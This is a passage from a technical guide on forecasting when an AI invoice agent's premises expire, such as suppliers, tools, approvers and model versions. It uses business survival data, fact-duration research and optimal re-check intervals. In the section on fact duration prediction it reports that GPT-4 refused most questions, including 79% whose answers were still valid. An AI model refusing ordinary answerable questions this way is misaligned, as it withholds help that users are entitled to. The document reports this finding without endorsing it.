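There are good tables for business closure, and they show that the closure rate depends heavily on a supplier's age. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *18 percent of businesses opening in March 1994 remained open* (2018) follows about 569,000 American business establishments for 23 years. About 20% closed in the first year, while about 4% of those that reached their early twenties closed each year. A constant rate fitted to the whole period would be 7% a year, which is far too low for a new business and too high for an old one.

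Sherwood News' *Half of new US companies disappear* (2025) gives survival figures from the same official source for businesses of several ages. The last column is calculated from these figures and is approximate because they combine businesses founded in different years.

| Age | Still open | Closed per year since the previous age |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 51.6% | 12% |
| 10 years | About 33% | 8% |
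| 20 years | About 20% | 5% |
| 30 years | About 13% | 4% |

A new supplier therefore has about an even chance of lasting five years, while a five-year-old supplier has about a 65% chance (33/51.6) of lasting another five. A twenty-year-old supplier has roughly the same chance of lasting another ten. If Harbour Packaging has traded for thirty years and the rate stays near 4%, its half-life is about 17 years. As in other mixed groups, the falling rate doesn't show that each supplier becomes safer as it ages.

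Software suppliers may be somewhat riskier than average. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *34.7 percent of business establishments born in 2013 were still operating* (2024), ten-year survival was 29.1% in the information sector, which includes software publishers, compared with 34.7% overall.

British figures follow a different pattern in the early years. Lancashire County Council's *Business demography* reports that about 93% of new businesses in England survived their first year, 54% of those born in 2021 survived three years, and 38% of those born in 2019 survived five. Treated as a single cohort, these figures imply that 6% to 7% close in the first year, about 24% a year in the second and third, and 16% a year after that. The first-year rate may be low because founders can live on their starting capital for a while, or because the register is slow to remove businesses that have stopped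 trading. Either way, a British supplier with one year of accounts still has a substantial risk of closing.

Survival rates also differ by the year a business started. In Lancashire, the North West and England, 60% to 63% of businesses started between 2013 and 2016 survived three years, compared with 50% to 54% of those started in 2021.

An overall business death rate is a poor substitute for rates by age. ONS, the British statistics office, counted 280,000 business deaths in 2024, or 9.8% of all businesses. That rate would give Harbour Packaging a half-life of under seven years, but young businesses account for much of the rate, and Harbour Packaging is no longer young.

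The definition of a death also varies. The American tables track establishments, which Grimoldby (2026) distinguishes from firms in *The Age of Oregon's Private Business Establishments*. An establishment is usually a single location, and a firm may own several. If Harbour Packaging closes one of its two warehouses, the tables record a death even though the firm is still trading. They may record no death if a competitor buys the firm and keeps both warehouses open, even though premise 10 has expired.

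### Why the product can end first

A business survival table can reveal little about how long a product will last. Humane, an American start-up, sold the AI Pin, a wearable assistant that sent its user's questions to Humane's servers. On 18 February 2025, the computer maker HP announced that it would buy much of Humane's technology and hire many of its staff for $116 million, but it did not take over the pin. Humane told customers that the device would stop connecting to its servers on 28 February, ten days later. The first buyers had received their pins in April 2024, so the service lasted less than eleven months. The staff who moved to HP carried on working, and a table of business closures might not have recorded the end of the service.

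A company that needed a month to replace such a service would have had to start before any announcement.

Suppliers also withdraw products while they are still in business, as OpenAI did with its video interface and other providers regularly do with older models. If only the supplier can run a service, the chance that the service is still available at time t can't exceed the chance that the supplier still exists, so the supplier's survival curve is an upper limit. There are exceptions: a firm that buys and absorbs the supplier may keep the product going, and software installed on the company's own computers may keep working for years after its maker has closed.

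The actual figure can be far below that limit, and old product lists can be used to estimate it. Suppose the ledger's vendor offered eight products in November 2021 and still offers five of them five years later. The withdrawal rate is −ln(5/8)/5, or 0.094 a year. This list can include only withdrawals by a vendor that survived, so the company should add the rate of closure, which is about 0.04 a year for a vendor more than twenty years old.

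| Premise | Rate per year | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor is in business | 0.04 | 17 years |
| The vendor is in business and still offers the product | 0.13 | 5 years |

The 95% range for the withdrawal rate is wide, from 0.02 to 0.27 a year, because there were only three withdrawals. The vendor may keep its main product much longer than its minor ones, so the company should find out which of the eight products resemble the ledger. Acquisitions would raise the rate, and the company could count how many of its own past suppliers were acquired.

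Changed terms are probably the most frequent of the four events and the least recorded. To estimate their rate, the company can count the notices of new prices, limits and conditions in its mailbox and divide by the years its contracts have run. It should count fixed-term contracts separately. A three-year agreement that fixes the ledger's price and the number of entries per day makes a change unlikely until the renewal date, when both may change at once. For those premises, the renewal date is a better forecast than an average rate.

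## Forecasting how long one particular fact will last

In the invented directory record, 30 of 120 managers lost their post or approval authority within a year, so every approver gets the same 25% risk. Ruth Keller's own risk may be much lower, or much higher if she has already accepted another job. A forecast for her would start from the class rate and adjust it using what the company knows about her. Researchers have tried to automate such forecasts for large numbers of facts, and their results give some idea of how much more accurate they can be than the class rate.

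### Fact duration prediction

*Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (Zhang and Choi, 2023) defined fact duration prediction as the task of estimating how long a given fact remains true. For example, the statement that Athens hosted the last Summer Olympics was true for four years.

The models were versions of BERT, a small language model from 2018, trained on two kinds of data. The first was Wikidata facts of 70 types, with each fact's duration measured from the start date of one answer to the start date of the next. The second was news sentences that mention a duration, such as a report that a goalkeeper had signed a 12-month contract. The models learned to fill in the missing duration at the end of each statement. One version gave a probability to each of 13 durations, and another gave a single number.

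The test used 322 questions people had typed into a search engine, all with answers that change over time. The models' predictions were within three years of the true duration for 65% of the facts, compared with 11% for a baseline that always guessed the average. That baseline was easy to beat because a few very long-lived facts pull the average up, while most facts in such questions last between one and ten years. Always guessing four years would probably have scored far better.

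The mean error was still above eight years, compared with 10.6 for the average. If 65% of the predictions were within three years, the other 35% must have been off by at least 17 years on average. Training on news alone worked poorly. It taught the models to distinguish facts that last hours from facts that last decades, but choosing between one year and two usually requires knowledge of the particular fact.

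The predicted durations may also be too short because of censoring. Every Wikidata fact in the training set and every fact in the test had already been replaced by a new answer, so facts that were still true were left out. The models also don't use the date a fact became true, which matters for estimating how much longer the fact about Keller will last.

Zhang and Choi then used the predictions to adjust the confidence of two question-answering systems that had learned their answers in 2018. By 2021, 157 of the 322 answers had changed. They multiplied each system's confidence in an answer by the predicted probability that the fact would last at least three years. The table gives the calibration error, which is the average gap between a system's confidence and the share of its answers that are right.

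| Adjustment | System answering from memory | System reading Wikipedia from 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.265 | 0.433 |
| Same reduction for every answer | 0.180 | 0.259 |
| Reduction based on each fact's predicted duration | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| Zero confidence in every answer that had changed | 0.116 | 0.172 |

Using predicted durations roughly halved the error, but lowering confidence in every answer by the same amount achieved 63% of that improvement for the first system and 88% for the second. Most of the improvement therefore came from knowing that many facts would change, rather than which ones. Adjusting confidence by predicted duration also did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC stayed at 0.77 for the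 first system and rose from 0.63 to 0.65 for the second.

The version that predicted a single number could only leave an answer's confidence unchanged or cut it to zero, and its calibration errors were higher, at 0.185 and 0.268. A forecaster should therefore give the company a probability for each period instead of one expiry date.

Zhang and Choi also tested GPT-4, which refused to answer 95% of the questions whose answers had changed and 79% of those whose answers hadn't. An agent that was equally cautious about its premises would rarely act on an expired one, but it would also fail to act on most of those that were still valid.

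### Predicting which Wikidata entries change

Shrinivasan and Razniewski took on the simpler task of predicting whether a given property of a person or organisation would change between 2017 and 2020. As before, they counted a change only if the new value was dated within the period. For each property they trained a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, and tested it on equal numbers of changed and unchanged cases. The F1 score combines the share of predicted changes that were real with the share of real changes that the model predicted.

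| Property | Words in the Wikipedia article | Age | What happened to similar entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footballer's team | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Politician's office | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Actor's awards | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Football club's head coach | 0.64 | | 0.60 |

Of these, the head coach is the closest to premise 8 and was the hardest to predict. On a balanced test, a model that always predicts a change has an F1 score of 0.67, which is higher than either figure for coaches. The article-based model still did somewhat better than guessing, because its precision and recall imply that it classified about 62% of the coaches correctly.

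The best scores also come partly from detecting changes that had already happened. The Wikipedia articles were the latest versions, which could mention a transfer or an election during the three years, and words such as "2018" and "2019" counted in favour of a change. The scores for similar entries have the same weakness, since they use what happened to those entries during the same period. A forecaster in 2017 would have had neither the later articles nor those outcomes. Age was available in advance, and it predicted changes well for footballers, who tend to change teams more often before 30, but hardly at all for politicians and actors.

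A balanced test also makes a forecast of rare events look more accurate than it would be in use. The footballer model caught 85% of the changes, and the published figures imply that it raised a false alarm for about 20% of the players who stayed. With equal numbers of each, 81% of its alarms were right. If only 5% of premises expired during the period, the model would raise 43 correct alarms and 189 false ones for every 1,000 premises, and only 18% of its alarms would be right. An owner could still use the alarms to decide which premises to check first, but they would be a poor reason to switch an agent off.

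### Freshness scores and signals inside a model

Software that supplies an agent with stored facts increasingly estimates how current each one is. When the memory system in *Caching for the Future* (2026) stores a fact, it uses a language model to estimate how perishable the fact is and over what period it will lose its value. If that fails, the system falls back on a keyword rule that, for example, treats text containing "today" as highly perishable. The procedure does not learn from how long earlier facts lasted.

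Syed, Silaghi and colleagues (2026), in *Chronofy*, tested whether a freshness score can reveal wrong answers. Their system gives each piece of evidence a validity of

q × exp(−β × age),

where q is the reliability of the source and β is the decay rate for that type of fact. An answer is only as valid as the weakest piece of evidence behind it. On 897 questions about news, this score had an AUROC of 0.479 for telling right answers from wrong ones, so it did no better than chance. The language model's own confidence reached 0.556.

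Syed and colleagues attribute this to the test, which supplied only passages already selected as relevant, so the validity scores varied little. Using the same decay rate for all news probably contributed too, because the score then mostly reflected the age of the oldest passage and couldn't separate a lasting fact from a fleeting one.

They also report that the score flagged 84 of the 341 confidently wrong answers, or 24.6%. But it flagged 29.4% of all answers, so flagging the same share at random would have caught more of the confident mistakes.

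Chronofy did better at finding relevant evidence, where the best decay rate depended on the type of fact. In hospital records, the best rate was zero for diagnoses, and the rate for laboratory results was fifty times the rate for vital signs. These rates describe how quickly old evidence stops being useful for a search, so the company can't use them as hazard rates. Keller also either has her authority or doesn't, while the theory behind the formula is about measurements that drift back towards an average, such as a potassium level.

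Elbadry and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activity as it answers, to recognise facts that had changed since the model's training. On facts the probe hadn't seen, its AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.95 in six small open models. Methods based on the models' confidence, or on probes trained for other purposes, averaged between 0.49 and 0.57. Confidence was a poor guide because the models often recalled outdated facts readily. Screening the answers by uncertainty missed 55% of the outdated ones that had been right at the time of training.

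A model can't have learned of a change that happened after its training, so the probe must detect something else, perhaps how likely a fact is to change. The test covered only four types of fact. If coaches change more often than owners, a probe could do fairly well by recognising the type of fact, which amounts to using the rate of change for its class.

Elbadry and colleagues tried to rule out such explanations by giving pairs of models identical questions about facts that had changed after one model's training but before the other's. The probe gave the older model the higher score in at least 97.5% of comparisons, so the score depends on the model as well as the question. However, the older model's higher score may only reflect that the question's year is later than its training data. The method is of little use to the wholesale company because most providers don't let customers read a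 model's internal activity, and facts such as Keller's authority were probably never in the training data.

### Tests of current forecasters

No published test seems to have measured how well current models or human forecasters predict whether a large set of existing facts will still be true on given dates. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It tested how well 12 models could separate questions with lasting answers from those with changing ones. GPT-4.1 had an F1 score of 0.81 and the best model 0.88, compared with 0.64 for random guesses. A small classifier trained for the task reached 0.91. Software can therefore identify many of the facts that need an expiry estimate, but the models didn't have to predict dates and are now more than a year old.

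Tests of forecasting in general are more recent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that several AI systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it extrapolated their accuracy. In early results, seventeen AI entries ranked above the superforecasters on questions generated from data series such as share prices, which largely require looking up data and working out base rates. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a reply from a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the benchmark's other questions, taken from prediction markets, overlap with the data-series questions. One of the market questions was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July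 on record.

These results suggest that a current AI system could help the company find a suitable reference class and calculate its rate. The system's interpretation of evidence about a single fact calls for more caution. FutureSearch, a forecasting firm, examined the mistakes AI agents made on 1,417 questions about events in late 2025. The agents often projected a past rate forward without checking whether the process behind it was still running, and they treated public statements as firm commitments. They also overlooked that a deadline, such as the date a law takes effect, gives politicians a reason to act before it. That last mistake would matter when forecasting legal premises like Colorado's start date of 30 June 2026.

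The wording of the question may affect the answer too. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites one study in which models' answers tended to favor change and another in which they favored the status quo. An owner who asks a model whether the bank will still accept the sign-in method in June should also ask, in a separate session, whether the bank will have stopped accepting it by then. If the two probabilities don't add up to roughly 100%, neither is reliable.

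### Adjusting a class rate

An announced end date is more informative than any of these methods. Suppose the bank announces that it will withdraw the sign-in method on 1 March, and it has kept eight of its last ten such dates and postponed the other two. The probability that premise 4 still holds is then close to 100% until the end of February and about 20% on 2 March. The company needs the class rate only to estimate the small risk that the premise fails earlier.

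Contract terms also concentrate the risk on particular dates. If the ledger's price is fixed until 31 December, the company might put the chance of a change before then at 2%. If the vendor changed the price at two of the last five renewals, the chance that today's price lasts past the renewal is 0.98 × 0.6, or 59%.

Recent instability calls for a compromise between a fact's own record and that of its class. Karhade estimates shelf lives in this way at three levels: the type of fact, the setting and the individual case. A new case starts with the rate of its group, and its own history counts for more as it accumulates. For a single rate, a simple version is

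adjusted rate = (w × class rate + x) / (w + T),

where x is the number of changes to this fact in T years of observation, and w is the number of years of observation that the class rate is worth. If the underlying rates within the class follow a gamma distribution, a common choice for rates, w is their average divided by their variance. The more the members of a class differ, the less weight the class rate gets.

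Suppose that output fields like the invoice total change 0.5 times a year on average, with a variance of 0.125 between fields, so w is 4 years. The document reader's vendor has changed the invoice total field three times in the past year. The adjusted rate is (4 × 0.5 + 3)/(4 + 1), or 1.0 a year, which gives a half-life of about eight months. The class rate alone would give 17 months, and the field's own record alone would give less than three months. Even the adjusted rate would be too high if the field was new and the vendor was still correcting early mistakes, as publishers in the MCP registry often do.

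Some signs point to a higher risk over a long period but not to a particular date. A new chief financial officer may be such a sign for the approvers under that officer. If past records show that approvers lost their authority r times as fast in the year after such an arrival, the company can multiply the hazard by r, which raises the survival curve to the power r. If r is 2, Keller's 75% chance of lasting a year falls to 0.75², or about 56%.

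### Bayes' rule for one approver

A forecaster can weigh a more specific sign of change with Bayes' rule, which combines the class rate with how often the sign appears before an expiry and how often it appears otherwise. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation* cites research finding that people often neglect base rates when given probabilities but do better with counts, so it helps to imagine 1,000 approvers like Keller.

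At the class rate of 0.29 a year, about 70 of 1,000 approvers will lose their authority in the next three months and 930 will keep it. Now someone in Keller's department asks for a second person to get access to the approval screen. Suppose the company's records show that such a request preceded 60% of past losses by three months or less, but was also made for 5% of the approvers who then kept their authority for at least three more months.

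| | Lose authority within three months | Keep it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request made | 42 | 47 | 89 |
| No request | 28 | 883 | 911 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

Of the 89 approvers with a request, 42 lose their authority, so Keller's risk rises from 7% to 47%. Odds give the same result. The request is 12 times as likely before a loss as otherwise (60% divided by 5%), and multiplying the original odds of 70 to 930 by 12 gives about 0.9 to 1. Without a request, the risk falls to 28 in 911, or 3%.

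The 60% would probably come from very few cases. If it were six losses out of ten, its 95% range would run from 26% to 88%, and Keller's risk could be anywhere from 28% to 57%. This uncertainty hardly affects the decision whether to ask her, because even 28% is four times the class rate.

A second sign needs more caution. If the personnel office also advertises Keller's job, and that sign is also 12 times as likely before a loss, multiplying again would put her risk at 92%. But both signs may come from the same planned move, in which case the advertisement adds much less. To estimate how much, the company would have to count how often the two signs appeared together.

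### When to leave the class rate alone

Evidence about a single case can make a forecast worse. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) gave small language models news articles and had them forecast 500 questions from prediction platforms, 15% of which resolved yes. They scored the forecasts by the average squared gap between probability and outcome, so lower is better. Giving every question a probability of 15% scored 0.127, while the models given news articles scored between 0.184 and 0.250. One model's average forecast rose from 20% with no articles to 46% with three to five, as if any article on the subject made the event more likely.

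The constant forecast had an unfair advantage, because nobody knew the 15% beforehand. Larger models would probably also do better. Market prices scored 0.074, so forecasters who weighed the evidence well gained a lot from it. But *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) also found that recent news sometimes made models' forecasts worse, for instance when the models gave too much weight to rumours.

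Improving on a good starting estimate is harder still. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price for some questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026 scored worse than the price they were given, and that none clearly beat it. A class rate based on four expiries is much cruder than a market price, so it is easier to improve on, but forecasters will still be tempted to adjust it too much.

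The company should not adjust the rate for a sign if it has no record of how often such signs turn out to be false alarms. Suppose a driver says that Harbour Packaging is about to be sold. If nobody has counted how many such rumours about suppliers proved false, any likelihood ratio would be a guess. The company can ask Harbour Packaging directly, and until it has an answer, the rate for firms of that age is the better forecast. The company also should not adjust the rate for something that already defines the class. If Keller is already in a class of approvers whose departments are being reorganised, counting the reorganisation again would overstate her risk.

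## Combining the estimates and deciding when to check again

The invoice agent works as intended only while all ten of its premises hold. If they expire independently, the chance that all of them still hold at time t is the product of the separate chances:

S(t) = S₁(t) × S₂(t) × … × S₁₀(t)

Engineers use this rule for machines that stop when any one part fails. NAVSEA, the US Navy's ship engineering command, traces it to the team behind the V-1 missile in the Second World War. Taking logarithms and differentiating turns the product into a sum, so the machine's hazard rate is the sum of its parts' hazard rates. The US Army Corps of Engineers' *ETL 1110-2-560* (2001), a technical guidance letter, notes that this is true whatever the shape of each part's survival curve.

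The table applies the rule to the ten premises, with illustrative constant rates.

| Kind | Premises | Rate of each, per year | Combined rate | Chance that all of this kind hold for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 50% |
| Tools | 4 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 30% |
| Rules | 2 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 74% |
| Approvers | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 67% |
| Supplier | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| All | 10 | | 2.7 | 7% |

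The median time to the first expiry is ln 2 / 2.7 years, or about 94 days. Apart from the model version, every premise has at least a 74% chance of lasting the year, but the chance that all ten last the year is only 7%. There is a 44% chance (1.2/2.7) that the first to expire will be a tool and a 26% chance that it will be the model version. If nobody repaired anything for a year, an average of 2.3 premises would expire.

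### How the answer moves with the rates

A rate of 0.7 a year for the model version means a half-life of one year. The 20 models from 2025 had a half-life of 18 months and none ended in its first year, so 0.7 suits a version that has already been out for some time. The rate of 0.2 for approvers is close to the turnover of chief financial officers at large American companies. The rate of 0.15 for a rule is a little above the rate for a sales tax that changes once a decade. The rate of 0.1 for the supplier combines the 0.04 a year at which thirty-year-old businesses close with an allowance for acquisitions.

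The evidence on tools varies most. Bharti found that servers in their tenth week in the public MCP registry changed their short descriptions 0.7 times per 1,000 server-days, or 0.26 times a year per server, which is close to the 0.3 in the table. But the same servers changed something in their records about 2.5 times a year, and the remote servers that Liu and colleagues monitored disappeared at a net rate of about 1.6 a year.

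| Change to the illustrative rates | Total rate | Median time to first expiry | Chance that all ten hold for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 94 days | 7% |
| Model version has a half-life of 18 months | 2.46 | 103 days | 9% |
| Model version is certain to last the year | 2.0 | 127 days | 14% |
| Approvers at 0.29 each, as in the invented directory | 2.88 | 88 days | 6% |
| Supplier at 0.04 | 2.64 | 96 days | 7% |
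| Tools at 1.6 each | 7.9 | 32 days | 0.04% |

Better data on the bank's and the ledger's interfaces would therefore improve the forecast far more than better data on Harbour Packaging.

A known end date can raise the median time to the first expiry while lowering the chance that every premise lasts the year. If the agent uses Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic doesn't plan to retire before 22 September 2027, the model version adds almost nothing to the risk until then. The median time to the first expiry, counted from early December 2026, rises to 127 days. But Anthropic will probably retire the model within a year of that date, so the chance that all ten premises last the whole year is well below 14% and could be close to zero.

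The calculation also treats the rates as known. Suppose the total is equally likely to be 1.35 or 4.05, for instance because nobody knows whether the vendors are in a period of rapid change. The chance that everything holds for a year is then the average of 26% and 2%, or 14%. Using the average rate of 2.7 gives only about 7%.

Some premises don't belong in the product because the company has a substitute for them. If a deputy has the same authority as Ruth Keller, large invoices get stuck only when both have lost that authority. The Corps of Engineers gives the formula for two such parallel parts as 1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂). If each person loses authority at a rate of 0.2 a year, adding the deputy raises the chance that someone can approve large invoices after a year from 82% to 97%. The gain is smaller if one reorganisation could remove them both.

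### Shared causes

Suppose a competitor buys a software supplier, closes its interface to outside customers and dismisses the wholesale company's contact there. This one event ends three premises. Their expiry rates are 0.1 a year for the supplier, 0.3 for the interface and 0.2 for the contact, and each rate includes such acquisitions, which happen at a rate of 0.08 a year. The sum of the three rates, 0.6, therefore counts each acquisition three times. Counting each acquisition once gives a rate of first expiry of 0.6 − 2 × 0.08 = 0.44 a year.

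| After one year | Independent | With the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of the three that have expired | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| All three still hold | 55% | 64% |
| All three have expired | 0.4% | 7.7% |

With the individual rates unchanged, the shared cause makes it more likely that all the premises hold, but also 17 times as likely that they all fail. A company that assumes independence will overestimate how often it has trouble and keep too few people ready for when several premises fail together.

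A shared event with rate s that ends m premises lowers the total rate by (m − 1)s. Suppose a reorganisation removes both approvers at a rate of 0.1 a year, one vendor's releases break both the document reader and the ledger at 0.2, and new payment laws change both the bank's sign-in method and the approval rule at 0.05. The total rate for the ten premises then falls from 2.7 to 2.35 a year. The median time to the first expiry becomes 108 days, and the chance that all ten hold for a year becomes about 10%. No set of shared causes could raise that chance above 50%, because the model version alone has a 50% chance of lasting the year.

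When premises share a cause, the expiry of one also makes it more likely that the others have expired. In the acquisition example, the chance that the supplier has gone after a year is 10%, but it rises to 44% if the company finds that its contact has gone. A failed check should therefore prompt a check of every premise with the same owner or vendor. In the MCP registry, Bharti found that the ten busiest of 11,900 publishers accounted for 17.7% of all changes, so sorting tools by vendor is a reasonable first step in looking for shared causes.

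### Harm and the re-check interval

The combined survival curve gives every expiry the same weight. If Harbour Packaging closes and nobody notices, the loss is small because the agent has little to pay it for, but a fraudster could empty the account if nobody notices that Paul Mertens has stopped examining changes to suppliers' bank details. The company therefore needs the expected loss for each premise, which depends on the hazard, the harm per day and the time until someone notices.

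Let c be the cost of one check, r the hazard and L the loss for each day that an expiry goes unnoticed. Checks every T days cost c/T a day. A premise that expires between two checks does so halfway through on average, so it goes unnoticed for T/2 days, a result that *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* gives for failures spread evenly between checks. The total cost per day is then

c/T + rLT/2.

The first term falls as T grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives c/T² = rL/2, and therefore

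T = √(2c/(rL)).

Suppose a check costs $50, the hazard is 0.5 a year and an unnoticed expiry costs $100 a day. That hazard is 0.00137 a day, so T is the square root of 730, or about 27 days.

| Re-check interval | Checks, per year | Expected loss, per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | $2,607 | $175 | $2,782 |
| 14 days | $1,304 | $350 | $1,654 |
| 27 days | $676 | $675 | $1,351 |
| 54 days | $338 | $1,350 | $1,688 |
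| 90 days | $203 | $2,250 | $2,453 |

The total cost barely changes when the checking interval is close to the best one. An interval k times too long or too short multiplies the cost by (k + 1/k)/2, so being wrong by a factor of two adds 25%. Raz found similarly little sensitivity in a model that allows for errors in the checks. In *Inspection policies*, Kaio and Osaki (1988) compared the best possible schedule for an ageing machine with three simpler ones, which cost less than 0.5% more.

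Even a poor estimate of a shelf life can be good enough to schedule checks. The estimate from the eight approvers was 0.30 a year, with a 95% range from 0.08 to 0.76. If the company plans with 0.30 and the true rate is at one end of that range, its costs are 11% or 23% higher than necessary, depending on the end. Counting every edit in a log as an expiry produces a larger error. It overstated the rate about elevenfold for the footballers in Wikidata, and an error of that size would raise the company's costs by about 80%.

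The formula assumes, among other things, that the hazard is constant. If the hazard changes with age, Kaio and Osaki's method amounts to using the same formula with the hazard at the premise's current age. In Bharti's data, the rate of description changes fell to between a tenth and a fifth of its initial level over a server's first ten weeks in the registry, so the interval between checks could grow two- to threefold in that time. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* also derives a schedule for an owner who doesn't know the probability of failure, by limiting the worst-case cost.

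The formula also assumes that checks never miss an expiry. If each check misses one with probability b, Kaio and Osaki's result for a constant hazard becomes

T = √(2c(1 − b)/(rL(1 + b))).

With one expiry in five missed, the interval in the example shortens from 27 to 22 days.

Finally, the loss has to grow the longer an expiry goes unnoticed. If the whole loss comes with the first wrong payment, a check the next day recovers nothing, so it is better to verify the premise immediately before each payment. Regular checks also save little if the expiry is immediately obvious, as when the bank rejects a sign-in.

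Here is the formula with invented costs for seven of the premises:

| Premise | Rate per year | Cost of a check | Loss per unnoticed day | Re-check interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The document reader returns the total in the right field | 0.3 | $1 | $500 | 2 days |
| Mertens examines changes to bank details | 0.2 | $5 | $1,000 | 4 days |
| Requests go to the tested model version | 0.7 | $1 | $50 | 5 days |
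| The sales tax rate is 20% | 0.15 | $20 | $300 | 18 days |
| Keller approves large invoices | 0.2 | $5 | $40 | 21 days |
| Harbour Packaging is in business | 0.1 | $5 | $10 | 60 days |
| No rule requires approval of small payments | 0.15 | $400 | $100 | 140 days |

The two approvers have the same hazard and checking cost, but Mertens is checked five times as often because his absence would do more damage. The legal search has a long interval mainly because a lawyer has to do it. A cheaper check, such as a weekly keyword search of the official gazette, would make the interval much shorter.

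An agent left to choose its own checks may not choose the ones that matter. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, gave language models six notes inherited from earlier work and let them look up the sources of two before deciding. One note said that a targeted discount had lost customers and should not be used again, but a newer record had withdrawn the ban. In the first run, six models looked up that note's source about one time in five, compared with one in three if they had picked at random. When the ban was out of date, 77% of their decisions still followed it. Replacing one of the two look-ups with that note's source cut this to 3%.

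Because Nakayashiki designed the scenario to make the outdated ban matter, it doesn't show how often agents make this mistake in ordinary work. In a related test, the models were told in one sentence to prefer notes that state a limit on what they may do, and this corrected almost all of the wrong decisions. Showing them the date of the newest source record did little. A company could give its agent a similar rule, or set the schedule itself.

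### When the budget is fixed

The company may not be able to afford checks as frequent as those in the table. Repeating the calculation with a limit on total spending stretches all of the intervals by the same factor. With half the budget, each interval doubles. The frequency of checks is still proportional to √(rL/c), so a premise with a higher hazard is checked more often, all else being equal.

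Cho and Garcia-Molina's result in *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness* seems to contradict this. They asked how a search engine should divide a fixed number of visits among web pages to keep as many of its copies as possible up to date. In their example, five pages change at different rates and the search engine can make five visits a day.

| Changes per day | Visits per day for the most up-to-date copies | Visits per day for the lowest average age |
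|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.15 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 1.36 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 1.35 | 1.03 |
| 4 | 1.14 | 1.07 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 1.09 |

The page that changes most often gets no visits. The reason can be seen in a case where the crawler can make only one visit, either to a page that changes nine times a day or to one that changes once. Halfway through the day, the slow page has a 50% chance of having changed. If it has, a visit then makes the copy correct for the remaining half-day, so the expected gain from visiting is a quarter of a day. A visit to the fast page midway through one of its nine periods also has a 50% chance of finding a change, but the new copy stays correct for only an eighteenth of a day, so the expected gain is a ninth as large.

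Their formula also lets us compare the best allocation with simpler policies for the five pages. The best allocation keeps 37.4% of the copies up to date on average, equal visits keep 36.5%, and visits in proportion to the rate of change keep only 31.7%. So most of the benefit comes from avoiding the proportional policy, which many people would choose by instinct.

The advice to skip the fastest-changing items depends on a severe shortage of checks. The five pages change 15 times a day in total, and the crawler makes only five visits a day. But the invoice agent's ten premises expire 2.7 times a year, and checking them all weekly would take 520 checks. When checks far outnumber changes, the fraction of time an item is out of date is about half its rate of change divided by the rate of checking. The best checking frequency then rises with the square root of the rate of change, as in the formula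 for T.

The best schedule also depends on what it is meant to minimise. In Cho and Garcia-Molina's first column, that is the number of copies that are wrong at a given moment, regardless of how long they have been wrong. In the last column, it is the average age of the errors, with up-to-date copies counting as zero, and the fastest-changing page gets the most visits. An unnoticed expiry that costs $100 a day is more like the last column. Both columns treat all pages as equally important. Avrachenkov and colleagues recount that later work weighted pages by importance, which changed the best policy substantially.

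Even where the result applies, a deployment's owner should be cautious about copying the search engine, because a search engine can tolerate an old copy of a news page. If an agent depends on a price that changes faster than anyone can check it, the owner should have the agent look up the price each time it needs it.

Directing checks at whatever has changed before has a different weakness, because it misses anything new or previously stable. Bharti tested this approach by ranking the registry's servers by past changes and checking the top 5%. Among servers already known at the time of the ranking, this caught about 20% of those that later changed their descriptions. It caught only 9% to 12% of all servers that later changed them, because roughly half of those were new and had no history. In the shorter of two test periods, only 5% of servers had ever changed their description before, so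 past changes gave no basis for ranking the rest. For the invoice agent, this is a reason to reserve some checks for newly added tools and for premises that have not changed before.

*ERRAND* (Wu, Ding and Huang, 2026) studied an agent whose checks take up its own working time. In a simulated world, a small language model carried out 2,000 steps using 26 facts, some of which changed without notice. It could use at most 12 steps in every 100 for checks.

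| Policy | Success on steps where the facts mattered |
|---|---|
| No checks | 51.1% |
| Random checks | 60.8% |
| Checks at fixed intervals | 61.4% |
| Checks as soon as any doubt arises | 61.9% |
| Checks by expected value (ERRAND) | 71.9% |

If q is the probability that a fact has expired, ERRAND values a check at the smaller of two expected losses. The first is q times the loss from relying on an expired fact, and the second is 1 − q times the loss from giving up a fact that still holds. A check is therefore worth nothing if the fact is certain to hold or certain to have expired. The method then accounts for how often the agent uses the fact and how long the answer will stay useful. This is close to weighting by harm, except that a premise the company already believes has expired needs to be replaced rather than checked.

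The method's developers ran these tests in simulated worlds they built themselves, so the ten-point margin may not hold elsewhere. In a second simulated world, a schedule based on published half-lives succeeded on 68.3% of steps when facts changed about as expected, but on only 46.7% when the true rates moved far from those half-lives. ERRAND stayed between 66.5% and 69.7%. A checking interval close to the best one may do almost as well, but a fixed schedule still needs new rates when facts start changing faster.

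### Fixed dates and triggers

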